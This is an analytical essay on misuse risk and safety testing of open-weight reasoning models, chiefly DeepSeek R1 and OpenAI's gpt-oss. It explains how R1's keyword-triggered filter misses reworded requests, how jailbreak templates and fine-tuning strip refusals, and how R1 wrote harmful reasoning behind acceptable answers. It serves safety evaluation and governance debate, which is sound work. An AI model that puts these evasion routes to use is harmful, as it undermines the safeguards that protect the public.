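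### What R1 added

R1 and DeepSeek's chat model V3 share a base model, so comparing them roughly shows what the reasoning training contributed. On the 2024 AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, R1 solved 79.8% of the problems at the first attempt and V3 solved 39.2%. R1-Zero, an experimental version that DeepSeek trained from the same base with reinforcement learning alone, solved 77.9%, so almost all of the gain in mathematics seems to have come from reinforcement learning. However, R1-Zero was a poor chatbot and followed precise instructions about the form of an answer only 46.6% of the time, compared with 86.1% for V3.

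A model can score well on an old competition because the answers were in its training data. DeepSeek removed about six million texts from its mathematics training data because they overlapped with test questions, but it concedes that this method misses paraphrases. The 2025 AIME is better evidence because its problems appeared after training. R1 solved 75% of them, while V3 averaged 22%.

Most misusers don't want help with mathematics, so R1's coding results are more relevant. In competitive programming, R1 outperformed 96.3% of human participants and V3 outperformed 58.7%. The difference was much smaller on a test of repairing faults in real software, where R1 fixed 49.2% and V3 fixed 42.0%. DeepSeek attributes the smaller gain to having little training data of that kind. Breaking into a real system is probably more like the repair test than a programming contest, so the contest scores may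 overstate how much R1 could help an attacker in early 2025.

R1 also improved in subjects closer to weapons. On a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, it scored 89.8% in chemistry, compared with 80.1% for V3, and 90.7% in biology, compared with 88.1%. It gained even more in law, rising from 55.1% to 66.7%, although its reasoning training concentrated on mathematics, code, science and logic. DeepSeek writes that the improvements outside the sciences surprised it, and suggests that long reasoning helps a model understand the question. These results are further evidence that reasoning training transfers to other subjects, but R1's later general training may have contributed, and answering exam questions is very different from carrying out a crime. On doctoral-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, compared with 81.2% for human experts with web access.

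For someone choosing among downloadable models, the right baseline for R1 is QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model Alibaba had already released, rather than V3. QwQ-32B-Preview scored 50.0% on the 2024 AIME, so R1 improved on the freely available math performance by about 30 points. DeepSeek did not produce a comparable figure for a harmful task, either on its own or in response to the referees' requests.

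The reasoning training cost only $294,000. The run that produced R1-Zero used 512 chips for about 198 hours and cost $202,000. The final R1 took roughly another 80 hours and cost $82,000, and creating the worked examples cost $10,000. Scientific American puts the cost of the base model at about $6 million, so reasoning training made up less than 5% of the combined cost. These figures exclude DeepSeek's earlier experiments on smaller models.

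Anyone could download R1 for free, so the cost of training it matters more to a group that wants to repeat the method with its own reward. Such a group could start from V3, which DeepSeek had released in December 2024, and avoid the larger expense of training a base model. A well-funded criminal organisation could afford the remaining few hundred thousand dollars, but it would also need skilled engineers and an automatic way to score the answers.

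### What the referees found missing

In an editorial published with the paper, *Nature* reported that the referees had found too little information about safety tests, such as an estimate of how easy it would be to build an unsafe model from R1. This is the right question for an open-weight release, because a determined misuser can retrain the model instead of trying to prompt it past its refusals. DeepSeek could have answered it with a small experiment that trained R1 on a few hundred harmful answers, then measured how often it still refused and whether it reasoned as well as before.

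The referees' comments also led DeepSeek to tone down language that made the model sound human and to clarify what kinds of data it had used. OpenAI researchers reportedly believed that DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, but acknowledged that the base model, like most language models, had been trained on AI-generated text from the web.

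The dispute also bears on misuse because, if a developer could get a strong reasoning model only by copying a stronger one, companies could slow the spread of these abilities by guarding their models' outputs. DeepSeek tested this with Qwen2-Math-7B, an Alibaba model that was released before OpenAI's first reasoning model and so could not have been trained on its reasoning. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2-Math-7B scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's chat version. That is far below R1's score, but it suggests that a group with a base model and checkable problems can make considerable progress without copying a stronger model. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face and one of the referees, told Scientific American that other laboratories' attempts to replicate R1 also suggest this.

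### The filter

The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* includes DeepSeek's safety report. The report opens by acknowledging that open release brings a risk of misuse, then describes the "risk control system" around the company's own chat service.

After each exchange, the system compares the user's message with a list of keywords that often appear in sensitive requests. If it finds one, it sends the message and R1's answer to V3, with a prompt that sets out eleven safety standards. V3 identifies any standard that the answer violates, and the system then decides whether to retract the exchange.

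The standards cover advice on weapons, drugs, hacking and fraud, but also swearing, lottery predictions, promises the assistant cannot keep, and ways around network restrictions. They also require answers to comply with local laws and policies. An answer can therefore be "unsafe" under these standards without involving serious crime.

The first step looks for particular words in the user's message, so a request that avoids them never reaches V3. DeepSeek presumably accepted this weakness because V3 is a very large model and using it to review every exchange would be expensive.

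DeepSeek recommends that anyone who offers R1 as a service build a similar system. DeepSeek published the whole review prompt, though not the keyword list, and V3 is free to download, so a responsible company could reconstruct most of the filter. R1's downloadable weights don't include the filter, so someone who runs the model privately has only the refusals that DeepSeek trained into it, partly with 12,000 questions about harmlessness in the last stage of reinforcement learning.

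### How DeepSeek tested R1

The company began with six public benchmarks, which cover dangerous requests, social bias, hostile conversations and unnecessary refusals. It took four of the results from HELM, an independent evaluation platform, in April 2025 and ran the other two benchmarks itself, including HarmBench, the collection of harmful requests that Zhou and colleagues also used. DeepSeek found HarmBench's usual automatic judge unreliable and replaced it with OpenAI's GPT-4o, so its HarmBench scores are not directly comparable with other published ones.

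For its own benchmark, DeepSeek divided safety problems into 28 subcategories and wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each. It then translated them into English, for a total of 1,120 questions across both languages. GPT-4o labelled each answer unsafe, safe or a refusal, and agreed with human judges on more than 95% of a sample. An answer counted as safe if it addressed the question and warned the user about the risks, and DeepSeek preferred such answers to refusals.

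The company then translated the questions into 50 languages, for a total of 9,330 questions. It translated the full set into the common languages and part of the set into the rest. For the jailbreak test, it collected 2,232 prompt templates designed to defeat refusals and combined them at random with the original questions.

The table compares R1 and V3 with and without the filter. Higher scores are safer in the first two rows, and the other rows give percentages of answers.

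| Measure | R1 alone | R1 with filter | V3 alone | V3 with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench safety score | 35.0 | 89.3 | 67.0 | 96.0 |
| Safety score across 50 languages | 74.2 | 85.9 | 75.3 | 86.5 |
| Unsafe answers, in-house questions | 25.2 | 8.5 | 17.6 | 5.3 |
| Refusals, in-house questions | 5.6 | 27.3 | 8.1 | 25.4 |
| Unsafe answers, with jailbreaks | 85.9 | 4.3 | 36.4 | 2.3 |
| Refusals, with jailbreaks | 1.9 | 87.3 | 8.9 | 46.5 |

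On the in-house questions, the filter cut R1's unsafe answers by two thirds by refusing to answer. It also refused some questions that R1 had been answering safely, so the share of safe answers fell from 69.2% to 64.2%. That loss is modest for a set of sensitive questions, but the test doesn't measure how often the filter interrupts ordinary conversations that contain a listed word.

With the filter, R1 gave fewer unsafe answers under jailbreaks than to plain questions, probably because of how the test was designed. DeepSeek attached each jailbreak template to the original question, so any keyword in the question was still there, and the template may have added more. DeepSeek also instructed V3 to watch for manipulation attempts. The test doesn't measure how well the filter handles requests reworded to avoid the keywords, which a cleverer attacker would use.

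To score safety in each language, DeepSeek awarded five points for a safe answer, four for a refusal and none for an unsafe answer. A model that refused everything would therefore score 80, while R1 without the filter scored 74.2. DeepSeek calls a language high-risk for a model only if the score falls below 60, so up to 40% of the answers could be unsafe before DeepSeek applied that label. R1 had no high-risk languages by this standard, and its lowest score was 66.8, in Vietnamese. The filter added about 6 points in Khmer and almost 18 in Bengali.

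DeepSeek reports an average of 95.0 on the six public benchmarks with the filter and 85.9 without it. The averages differ only because of HarmBench, since DeepSeek used the same scores for the other five tests both times. Readers can therefore infer little from the lower average about how the model would do on those five tests without the filter.

### Claims that hold only with the filter

DeepSeek writes that R1 "performs exceptionally well" on questions about illegal and criminal behaviour. The next table gives each model's percentage of unsafe answers in the in-house tests. The figures for the Anthropic and OpenAI models include the effect of any filters those companies had in place.

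| Model | Questions about crime | All questions | All questions, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 14.1 | 10.7 | 26.2 |
| OpenAI o1 | 12.3 | 9.0 | 12.1 |
| GPT-4o | 22.5 | 22.0 | 30.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 14.5 | 13.8 | 29.7 |
| V3 alone | 17.3 | 17.6 | 36.4 |
| R1 alone | 28.9 | 25.2 | 85.9 |
| R1 with filter | 6.6 | 8.5 | 4.3 |

R1 did better on crime than any of the other companies' models with the filter, but worse than all of them without it. Eleven of the 28 subcategories concern crime and contain 440 questions in total, so R1 gave about 127 unsafe answers without the filter and about 29 with it. DeepSeek's praise is therefore accurate for its chat service but not for the model that people downloaded, though elsewhere in the same report the company places the unfiltered R1 among the "relatively unsafe models".

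The crime figure also combines very different subcategories, from hacking, drugs and violence to gambling, pornography, cults and cruelty to animals. None is devoted to chemical or biological weapons. DeepSeek gives no separate results for the subcategories, so readers cannot tell from this test whether R1 would help with an attack on a hospital's computers.

DeepSeek attributes the low HarmBench score to R1's poor performance on intellectual property, such as supplying the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World" on request. It reports that R1 showed strong safety on benchmarks for other subjects. If copyright accounted for most of the failures, the score of 35.0 would be much less worrying, since few people would consider supplying song lyrics as serious as helping criminals.

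Copyright requests alone don't explain R1's HarmBench score of 35.0. HarmBench contains 400 text requests, 100 of them about copyright. If DeepSeek used them all, R1 failed on 260. Even if it failed on every copyright request, it must also have failed on at least 160 of the other 300, or 53%. If DeepSeek used only 300 requests but kept all the copyright ones, R1 must have failed on at least 47.5% of the rest. Zhou and colleagues found a lower rate of harmful answers, 30%, on 200 HarmBench requests with a different judge, so copyright may explain a good part of the score, but many failures on more serious subjects remain.

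DeepSeek's own figures suggest another cause. When the judge saw R1's final answers without its reasoning, the unfiltered score rose from 35.0 to 58.0. So in many cases R1 wrote something harmful while reasoning but ended with an acceptable answer. A company can hide the reasoning from its customers, but anyone who runs the downloaded model can read it.

The explanation of the jailbreak results is also incomplete. DeepSeek says that open models face more severe jailbreak problems because people can run them locally without a filter. But Qwen2.5, which is also open, gave unsafe answers to 29.7% of the jailbroken questions, slightly fewer than GPT-4o. V3, which is open and shares R1's base model, gave unsafe answers to 36.4%. Openness alone therefore doesn't explain R1's rate of 85.9%, and the most likely further cause is its different training after the base model. The comparison can't separate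 the effect of the reasoning stage from that of the other stages, but it fits the loss of refusals that other researchers found in models trained to reason.

### The question about altered models

In these tests, DeepSeek varied the questions, language, wording and filter, but not the model. No experiment in the safety report trained R1 further, so the report does not supply the estimate that the referees found missing. Outside researchers had already addressed the point in February. In *Illusory Safety*, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025) concluded that R1's guardrails, like those of other open-weight models, were easy to remove, although they fine-tuned a distilled version with 70 billion parameters, not R1 itself.

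The jailbreak test makes the missing experiment less important as far as refusals are concerned. A downloader who pastes a template in front of a question gets an unsafe answer from the bare model most of the time, without doing any training. Removing R1's remaining refusals would make misuse more convenient, especially for people who receive an already altered copy.

Further training can also add ability, which a jailbreak test can't detect. Someone could train R1 on specialist material that DeepSeek left out, or reward it for successful cyberattacks. R1 was a better starting point for this than any earlier open model, because reinforcement learning needs a model that sometimes succeeds. To estimate the danger, researchers would have to train such a model in a controlled setting and have experts test it, which is much more work than counting refusals.

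DeepSeek also left the six distilled models out of its safety tests, though they are the ones most people could run. R1 has 671 billion parameters, while the distilled models have between 1.5 and 70 billion. The distilled models had no reinforcement learning, so they missed the stage that included the 12,000 harmlessness questions. Huang and colleagues reported a harmful score of 50.7 for the 32-billion-parameter version, which suggests that the distilled models were worth testing. Someone who runs a small model at home is also unlikely to set up V3 to check the answers.

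The filter therefore mitigated misuse only by users of DeepSeek's service and of any company that copied the system. It might stop an opportunist who asks the official chatbot for help with a crime, but it could not stop someone who had the weights, which was the risk the referees had raised.

### Was the review worth having?

*Nature*'s editorial argues that more companies should submit their models to peer review. Developers usually choose which tests appear in their own technical reports, while in peer review an editor chooses independent experts who can ask for more. The editorial adds that companies can do this without revealing their secrets, as long as they support their claims with evidence. Tunstall similarly told Scientific American that outsiders can hardly judge whether a model is risky unless developers routinely make much of this work public.

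The R1 case partly supports them. DeepSeek added the safety report in response to the referees, and its comparison of the model with and without the filter is valuable. A company planning to offer R1 to customers could learn from it that the model needed a filter, and a developer of the next open model could learn that jailbreak tests deserve attention before release. The figures are also unflattering enough that DeepSeek had little commercial reason to volunteer them.

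The review tested the conclusions less successfully. The claim about illegal behaviour stayed in, although a table on the preceding page contradicts it for the unfiltered model. *Nature* published the paper even though the central request about altering R1 went unanswered. The safety report is in a supplement that the journal printed unedited, where readers of the main article could easily miss it.

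Referees have many other things to check, and an expert on reinforcement learning may not notice that a keyword filter has passed an easy test. Subbarao Kambhampati, another referee, told Science News that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand" by submitting to review, which lets others verify and improve the algorithms. His reservations were mostly about whether the written reasoning reflects what happens inside the model.

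Huimin Peng, who works on AI governance at Guilin Medical University, published a critique of the R1 paper in the journal *Discover Artificial Intelligence* in 2026. In a later blog post, *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, Peng calls the safety evaluation very thorough but objects that all the testing is static. A fixed set of questions cannot reproduce how real attackers look for new ways around a model's safeguards. Peng also criticizes DeepSeek for disclosing too little about where its training data came from and for never discussing who is responsible if the model produces something harmful.

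The objection to static tests matters most for the filter. DeepSeek fixed its jailbreak templates in advance, so the 4.3% rate measures only how the filter handled those templates. An attacker who could see which requests failed and try again would probably do better. The objection hardly matters for the model alone, because even a static test produced unsafe answers 85.9% of the time.

Peng asks DeepSeek to document how it collected and cleaned its data and whether it had the right to use them. DeepSeek could do this without publishing R1's 800,000 worked answers, which could make misuse easier because other groups could use them for distillation. Withholding the answers offered little protection in this case, since anyone could generate new ones with R1 and the company's terms allowed it.

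Better paperwork would do less to settle who is responsible for misuse. Under the MIT licence, DeepSeek disclaims liability for what people do with the model, and in its safety report it asks other deployers to build their own filters. A company that offers R1 to the public can accept that responsibility, but when a fraudster runs the model privately, no one else can. Peng recommends multidisciplinary ethics reviews and independent audits, which might have caught the missing test but would do little to reduce the risk if they took place after the weights were released.

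If the referees had seen the safety report before 20 January, they could have asked for changes to the release as well as the paper. DeepSeek could have added more refusal training, which Yong and Bach later found to work with as few as 50 examples in a small model. It could have offered R1 only through its filtered service for a few months while outsiders tested it, or held back the weights until someone had tried altering them. None of these steps would have stopped a capable group from removing the refusals later, but holding back the weights would have left DeepSeek free to decide against releasing them.

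Delaying R1's release by eight months would have slowed other research. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that almost all the year's work on reinforcement learning in language models might have been influenced by R1. Much of that work depended on early access to the method and the model, and a competitor could have released something similar in the meantime. A review before release would therefore have to be much faster than a journal's, and could concentrate on the safety tests. Running 1,120 questions with and without jailbreak templates takes very little computing compared with training R1.

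DeepSeek doesn't say when it first ran the jailbreak test. The published comparison must date from after R1's release, because it includes Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic launched in February 2025. DeepSeek may have run an earlier version of the test on R1 alone, so readers cannot tell whether the company knew, when it released the weights, how easily jailbreaks worked.

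## OpenAI's gpt-oss: testing the worst case before releasing weights

R1's referees wanted to know how easily someone could make the model unsafe. OpenAI investigated that question for its own open-weight reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, before it released them on 5 August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers did what an attacker might do. They trained the larger model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, which they call malicious fine-tuning, and then measured how capable it had become.

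Developers of earlier open models had usually reported how often the released version refused harmful requests. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), gpt-oss-120b avoided unsafe answers in about 98% to 99% of tests with known jailbreaks. But further training that rewarded compliance reduced its refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero, and it still answered science questions as well as before.

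One biology test shows how misleading the usual approach of testing a model as released can be. Its long-form questions cover the stages of creating a biological threat, and experts score roughly 20%. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the maliciously fine-tuned version scored above the experts.

### The simulated attacker

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars. This attacker could retrain gpt-oss extensively but could not build an equally good model from scratch.

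OpenAI used 2.1 million hours of chip time to train gpt-oss-120b, which would cost about $4.2 million at the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for R1. An attacker with a seven-figure budget might be able to pay for that, so that limit depends mainly on expertise and data rather than money.

The team compared its altered model with o3, a closed OpenAI reasoning model, and with three open models: a later version of R1, Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot's Kimi K2. For biology, the team used a version of o3 that does not refuse requests, to approximate what an attacker might get by jailbreaking a closed model.

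The comparison with o3 mattered because OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High" capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. A model has High capability if it significantly increases existing routes to severe harm. In biology, this means giving novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get otherwise, to create known biological threats.

### What the altered model could do

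The table summarises the four main biology tests. The 80th percentile is the score that a fifth of the experts exceeded.

| Test | Expert score | Altered gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against the open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on biological threats | about 20% | above | below | no clear difference |
| Multiple-choice questions on practical knowledge | 63% (80th percentile); 80% (experts' most common answers) | between the two | one point above | about equal to Kimi K2 |
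| ProtocolQA: finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% (80th percentile); 42% (median) | below both | below | slightly above R1 |
| TroubleshootingBench: finding errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% (80th percentile) | below | below | clearly above all three |

The one-point lead over o3 is probably noise. Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final version of gpt-oss, and in the model card's results for the release version, o3 comes first on that test too. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the altered model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than R1 with web browsing.

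In cybersecurity, the extra training achieved little. The altered model scored three points below o3 on professional-level hacking puzzles. Neither model could complete any of five simulated attacks on a computer network without help. Wallace and colleagues tried several other ways to improve the results, and none added more than four points.

An attacker can also just keep trying. To estimate how much this would help, the team fitted a curve for the share of puzzles solved within $k$ attempts:

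$$\text{share solved} = 1-(1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success on one attempt, and $\alpha$ reflects how far repeated attempts fail for the same reasons. With a hypothetical $p$ of 5%, twelve attempts would solve 46% of the puzzles if they were independent ($\alpha=1$), but only 16% if $\alpha$ were 0.5. For the altered gpt-oss, the team estimated that solving 75% of the professional puzzles would take 367 attempts. Someone searching public code for flaws on their own computer could make that many attempts, but someone breaking into a live network would probably get caught first.

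### The argument for release

OpenAI first argued that gpt-oss fell below an absolute threshold, which it called High. It had already placed o3 below High, and the altered gpt-oss was, on the whole, no more capable than o3. Its internal Safety Advisory Group therefore concluded that gpt-oss would stay below High even if an attacker used OpenAI's own training methods on it.

The company then asked whether the release would still significantly advance what open models could do in biology. On most tests, at least one existing open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to biological capability but that its marginal risk was small.

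The comparison understated the other open models' worst case, because the team did not fine-tune them or give most of them the same tools. This strengthens the case for releasing gpt-oss. The main exception is TroubleshootingBench, which was designed to measure the hands-on knowledge that novices lack and was the test least likely to reward memorised answers. Even without malicious fine-tuning, gpt-oss clearly beat the other open models on it.

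Models with similar scores can also differ in how many people can use them. R1 is far larger than gpt-oss-120b, which fits on a single 80-gigabyte chip. If two models give equally good help but many more people can run and alter one of them, releasing that one adds risk. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate leaves out ease of use.

OpenAI also did not compare gpt-oss with other open models in cybersecurity, where its only baseline was o3. Only the biology results therefore directly support the claim that gpt-oss added little to existing open models. For cybersecurity, the case for release depended on the model staying below the absolute threshold. That was reasonable in August 2025, when the altered model failed every simulated network attack.

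### What the outside experts changed

OpenAI asked three outside parties to review its method: SecureBio, the evaluator METR, and Daniel Kang, who studies how AI agents exploit software flaws. They read an early draft and unpublished details of the training data, and could question the team for an hour. OpenAI reports that they made 22 recommendations and that it acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as urgent.

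Several of these changes improved the tests. OpenAI added training material on finding errors in laboratory procedures, the altered model's weakest area. It created a test with unpublished procedures, updated a virology test, and separated refusals from failures due to lack of ability. It also corrected an earlier version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated the models' performance.

OpenAI rejected three urgent recommendations. One was to have the model, in every test, generate several candidate answers and pick the best. OpenAI had tried this in some tests and expected little gain from extending it to the rest. Another was to work out how far an open model could make up for a closed model's refusals. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refused the mostly harmless questions in its tests, so the result would show little about malicious tasks.

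The third was to stop using ProtocolQA to decide whether a model had reached High, because the test covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. METR (2025) explains that o3 had beaten the expert baseline on all of OpenAI's four biology evaluations except ProtocolQA, so without that test, "no better than o3" would have been much less reassuring. OpenAI kept it because it gave a safety signal that the others did not. The results on TroubleshootingBench support that decision, since o3 and gpt-oss both scored below the experts there too.

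METR made 17 of the recommendations and considers five of its six urgent ones implemented. OpenAI only partly addressed the sixth, a call for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. It told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. Outsiders therefore cannot check the first step of the argument, that o3 was below High, or see how far below it was.

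The review was also narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a comparison of what the draft and the published paper said about thresholds, though it says its conclusions did not change.

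Wallace and colleagues described the training only in general terms and kept the altered models private. This secrecy was justified, because the full training details would help the kind of attackers the team was imitating. But it does not justify withholding the thresholds, since saying that a model reaches High when it beats experts on certain tests would not help anyone make a weapon.

### Could a better-resourced attacker do more?

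OpenAI's tests probably fell short of the worst case, though it is hard to estimate by how much. Wallace and colleagues list several possible reasons. Their specialist datasets were fairly small and had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Their agents used simple tools, while other researchers had got better results by dividing work among several agents. They also did not try teaching the model the hazardous biology that OpenAI had filtered out of the model's original training data.

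That filtering was the one safeguard that might have survived the release, because removing a model's refusals does not give it knowledge it never learned. But the filtering seems to have had little effect. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of some biology data used to train gpt-oss, yet with refusals removed, the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that reduction. Other teams have had more success with stricter filters. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that the details of the filtering may explain the difference.

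An attacker might also add back the knowledge that filtering left out. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that filtering worked well in open protein models but did not necessarily withstand fine-tuning. These are specialised models, so the result may not carry over to language models. An attacker could also give a language model the missing documents to read while it works.

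Attackers with resources like OpenAI's, such as a government, are best able to exceed OpenAI's efforts. But they could also train their own model, so they would gain less from gpt-oss than a weaker group would. A more troubling possibility is that a capable organisation improves the model for good reasons and publishes the result. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and releases the new weights. Less skilled people could then download abilities they could not have added themselves. OpenAI instructed METR to treat this case as out of scope.

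*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management of Open-Weight Frontier Models (2026)* argues for describing possible attackers more systematically and in finer detail. For gpt-oss, this would have meant making separate estimates for someone who downloads an altered copy, a small criminal group and a well-funded laboratory, and estimating what each could do without the model. OpenAI's tests used only questions and puzzles, so they measured uplift indirectly.

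The estimate also becomes outdated, because it covers only the training methods of mid-2025 and attackers can apply later ones to the same weights. The altered model failed at cybersecurity tasks mostly because it managed time poorly, used tools clumsily and gave up too early. Developers have since made agents much better in all three respects, so the cybersecurity estimate is probably the most outdated. An attacker in late 2026 would probably choose a newer open model, so how developers assessed those models matters more.

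### How small steps add up

Comparing each release only with existing open models can let risk build up over successive releases, even if the measurements are accurate. Suppose developers accept any release that scores no more than three points above the best open model. Ten such releases in a row could raise the best open score by 30 points, and every developer could truthfully say that its own model had added little. Wallace and colleagues give the same warning and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk.

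The comparison models changed during OpenAI's assessment. At first, the company compared gpt-oss mainly with R1, and SecureBio found that the altered gpt-oss generally did better. Then Alibaba released Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot released Kimi K2. OpenAI added both to the comparison and concluded that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art. That fairly described what people could download by August, but OpenAI's release looked safer because two competitors had released their models first. Casper and colleagues know of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported a test like OpenAI's before release. If careful developers judge their models against those of less careful ones, the less careful developers determine how much risk is acceptable.

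The baseline has risen a lot since then. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions across many subjects, gpt-oss-120b scored 14.9% without tools. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports 29.7% for Inkling, the open-weight model the American company released in July 2026, and 40.1% for Z.AI's open GLM 5.2. On fixing bugs in real software, gpt-oss-120b scored 62.4%, Inkling 77.6% and DeepSeek's V4 Pro 80.6%. These tests measure general ability, and the companies ran them in different ways, but a model that would have been a large advance in August 2025 could seem unremarkable less than a year later.

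An absolute threshold would stop this process, provided that developers keep it fixed and stop releasing weights when a model crosses it. OpenAI used one, which makes its argument stronger than a comparison with competitors alone. But a threshold gives outsiders little assurance if they cannot see it, because the company could move it without anyone noticing. Developers could also compare each new model with a fixed baseline, such as people with only a search engine, as well as with the latest open models. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend has changed what they should release.

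None of this shows that OpenAI should have withheld gpt-oss. Kimi K2 was already available, so withholding gpt-oss would have denied most misusers very little, and defenders and researchers would have lost a useful model. The objection is to justifying releases this way indefinitely.

### Who can repeat the test, and who has

OpenAI later said it had asked outsiders to review its method rather than repeat the work because the fine-tuning took so many resources. Repeating the work would take more than computing power. OpenAI also had its own training software, private datasets and unpublished test questions, and it recruited 19 scientists with doctorates to set the baseline for ProtocolQA and 12 for TroubleshootingBench. Few universities could match this, and a group that tried would also have to secure the dangerous model it had made.

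A cheaper version of this test would still be worth running. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and letting the model browse the web. A smaller developer could do both and compare the result with existing open models modified the same way. Casper and colleagues note that even attacks on models designed to resist tampering may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The cheaper test would show the minimum an attacker could achieve, but it could not establish the worst case. That is probably enough for a small model far behind the best open ones, and Tse and colleagues also recommend lighter checks for such releases.

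Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten language-model families, choosing the most downloaded 2025 release from each of ten organisations. Only OpenAI's documentation reported tests in which the developer had tampered with the model, and none of the ten described a staged release. Other developers may have run such tests without publishing them.

The clearest repetition since then is Thinking Machines Lab's testing of Inkling. The lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes a fine-tuning study to bring out the model's worst-case abilities, along with internal tests and tests by four outside organisations. One of them, FAR.AI, tried to elicit dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The outside testing went further than the outside review of gpt-oss in one respect, because all four organisations tested the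 model itself before release.

Thinking Machines Lab concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. It calls such a finding "important but not sufficient", and also considered whether the model's accessibility, ease of customisation, and ability to handle images and sound would make harmful abilities easier to use. Considering these factors fills one of the gaps in the gpt-oss assessment. The model card omits the scores for dangerous abilities, so readers have to trust the company's judgement. The company also sells a service for fine-tuning models, including Inkling, which gives it a commercial reason to favour release.

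In their November 2026 framework, Tse and colleagues call worst-case fine-tuning a necessary step before an open-weight release. They want developers to judge a model by what a well-resourced attacker could get it to do, and to repeat the relevant tests after any material change in training or tools. Z.AI co-wrote the framework, so at least one leading Chinese developer has endorsed the method. Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3 does not replace worst-case fine-tuning, because vetted partners who test a model without retraining it will not learn what capabilities an attacker could add.

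These tests now matter more than they did for gpt-oss. In August 2025, OpenAI could point out that even its best closed models were well below High in cybersecurity. By April 2026, according to Thinking Machines Lab, Anthropic had reported that its closed model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown software flaws and written working attacks without human guidance. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open models trail closed ones by six to 12 months. If that holds, comparable open models would appear between October 2026 and April 2027. The first developer to build one could not justify releasing it on the grounds that an equally capable open model was already available, and a worst-case test might well give a reason to keep the weights private.

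## Withholding as a mitigation: o1's method and the results held back in 2026

Besides keeping a model's weights private, a laboratory can show what the model does but withhold the training method, the evidence behind a claim or a particular discovery. Secrecy can hinder even a misuser who runs a model privately, where filters and trained refusals do little. It stops working once somebody else finds or copies the secret, so its value depends on how long that takes and on what people do in the meantime.

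### o1 and the 130 days after it

OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024 and let ChatGPT users try an early version the same day. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement, reported that o1 ranked in the 89th percentile in competitive programming and scored higher than people with doctorates on a set of science questions. It credited a large-scale reinforcement-learning algorithm that taught the model to use its chain of thought productively. OpenAI did not publish the algorithm, the training problems or the rewards.

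OpenAI also hid o1's raw reasoning. Customers paid for it but saw only a model-written summary. *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, by the programmer Simon Willison, quotes the company's explanation. OpenAI thought it might one day want to read the reasoning for signs that a model was manipulating its user. That works only if the model writes freely, so the company could not train the reasoning to follow its policies, and it did not want to show customers reasoning without that training. It also mentioned user experience and competitive advantage.

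The worry about showing raw reasoning was sound, because R1, without its filter, often wrote something harmful while reasoning and then gave an acceptable answer. That is a reason to hide the reasoning, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI also hid its training method. Competitive advantage would explain both. OpenAI did not mention fraud, hacking or weapons in its explanation, so any protection against misuse looks like a side effect.

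DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after the o1 announcement, and described how it had trained the model. R1 did about as well as o1 in mathematics and programming. Alibaba had released a weaker open reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, before R1.

OpenAI's secrecy probably caused only part of that delay. DeepSeek's two main reasoning runs took about 278 hours, or 12 days. If OpenAI had published everything in September and DeepSeek had started training the same day, R1 could have appeared at most about 118 days sooner. The real figure is likely to be much lower, because DeepSeek built R1 on V3, which it released only in December, and it may not have had a finished base model for part of the autumn. DeepSeek also already had GRPO, the algorithm it used, from its earlier work on mathematics. And competitors knew which approach to try, because OpenAI had announced that reinforcement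 learning on the chain of thought worked.

When DeepSeek published, the delay ended for everyone else too. A method stays secret only until the first capable group publishes it. Suppose that $n$ groups are looking for a method, and that each has a chance $q$ of finding and publishing it in any given month. If they work independently, the chance that it is still secret after $t$ months is

$$(1-q)^{nt}.$$

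With $q$ at 5%, a secret that two groups are pursuing has a 66% chance of lasting four months. With ten groups, the chance falls to 13%. Real groups are not independent. They read each other's papers, which shortens how long a secret lasts, but they may also all be waiting for the same prerequisite, such as a good enough base model, which would lengthen it.

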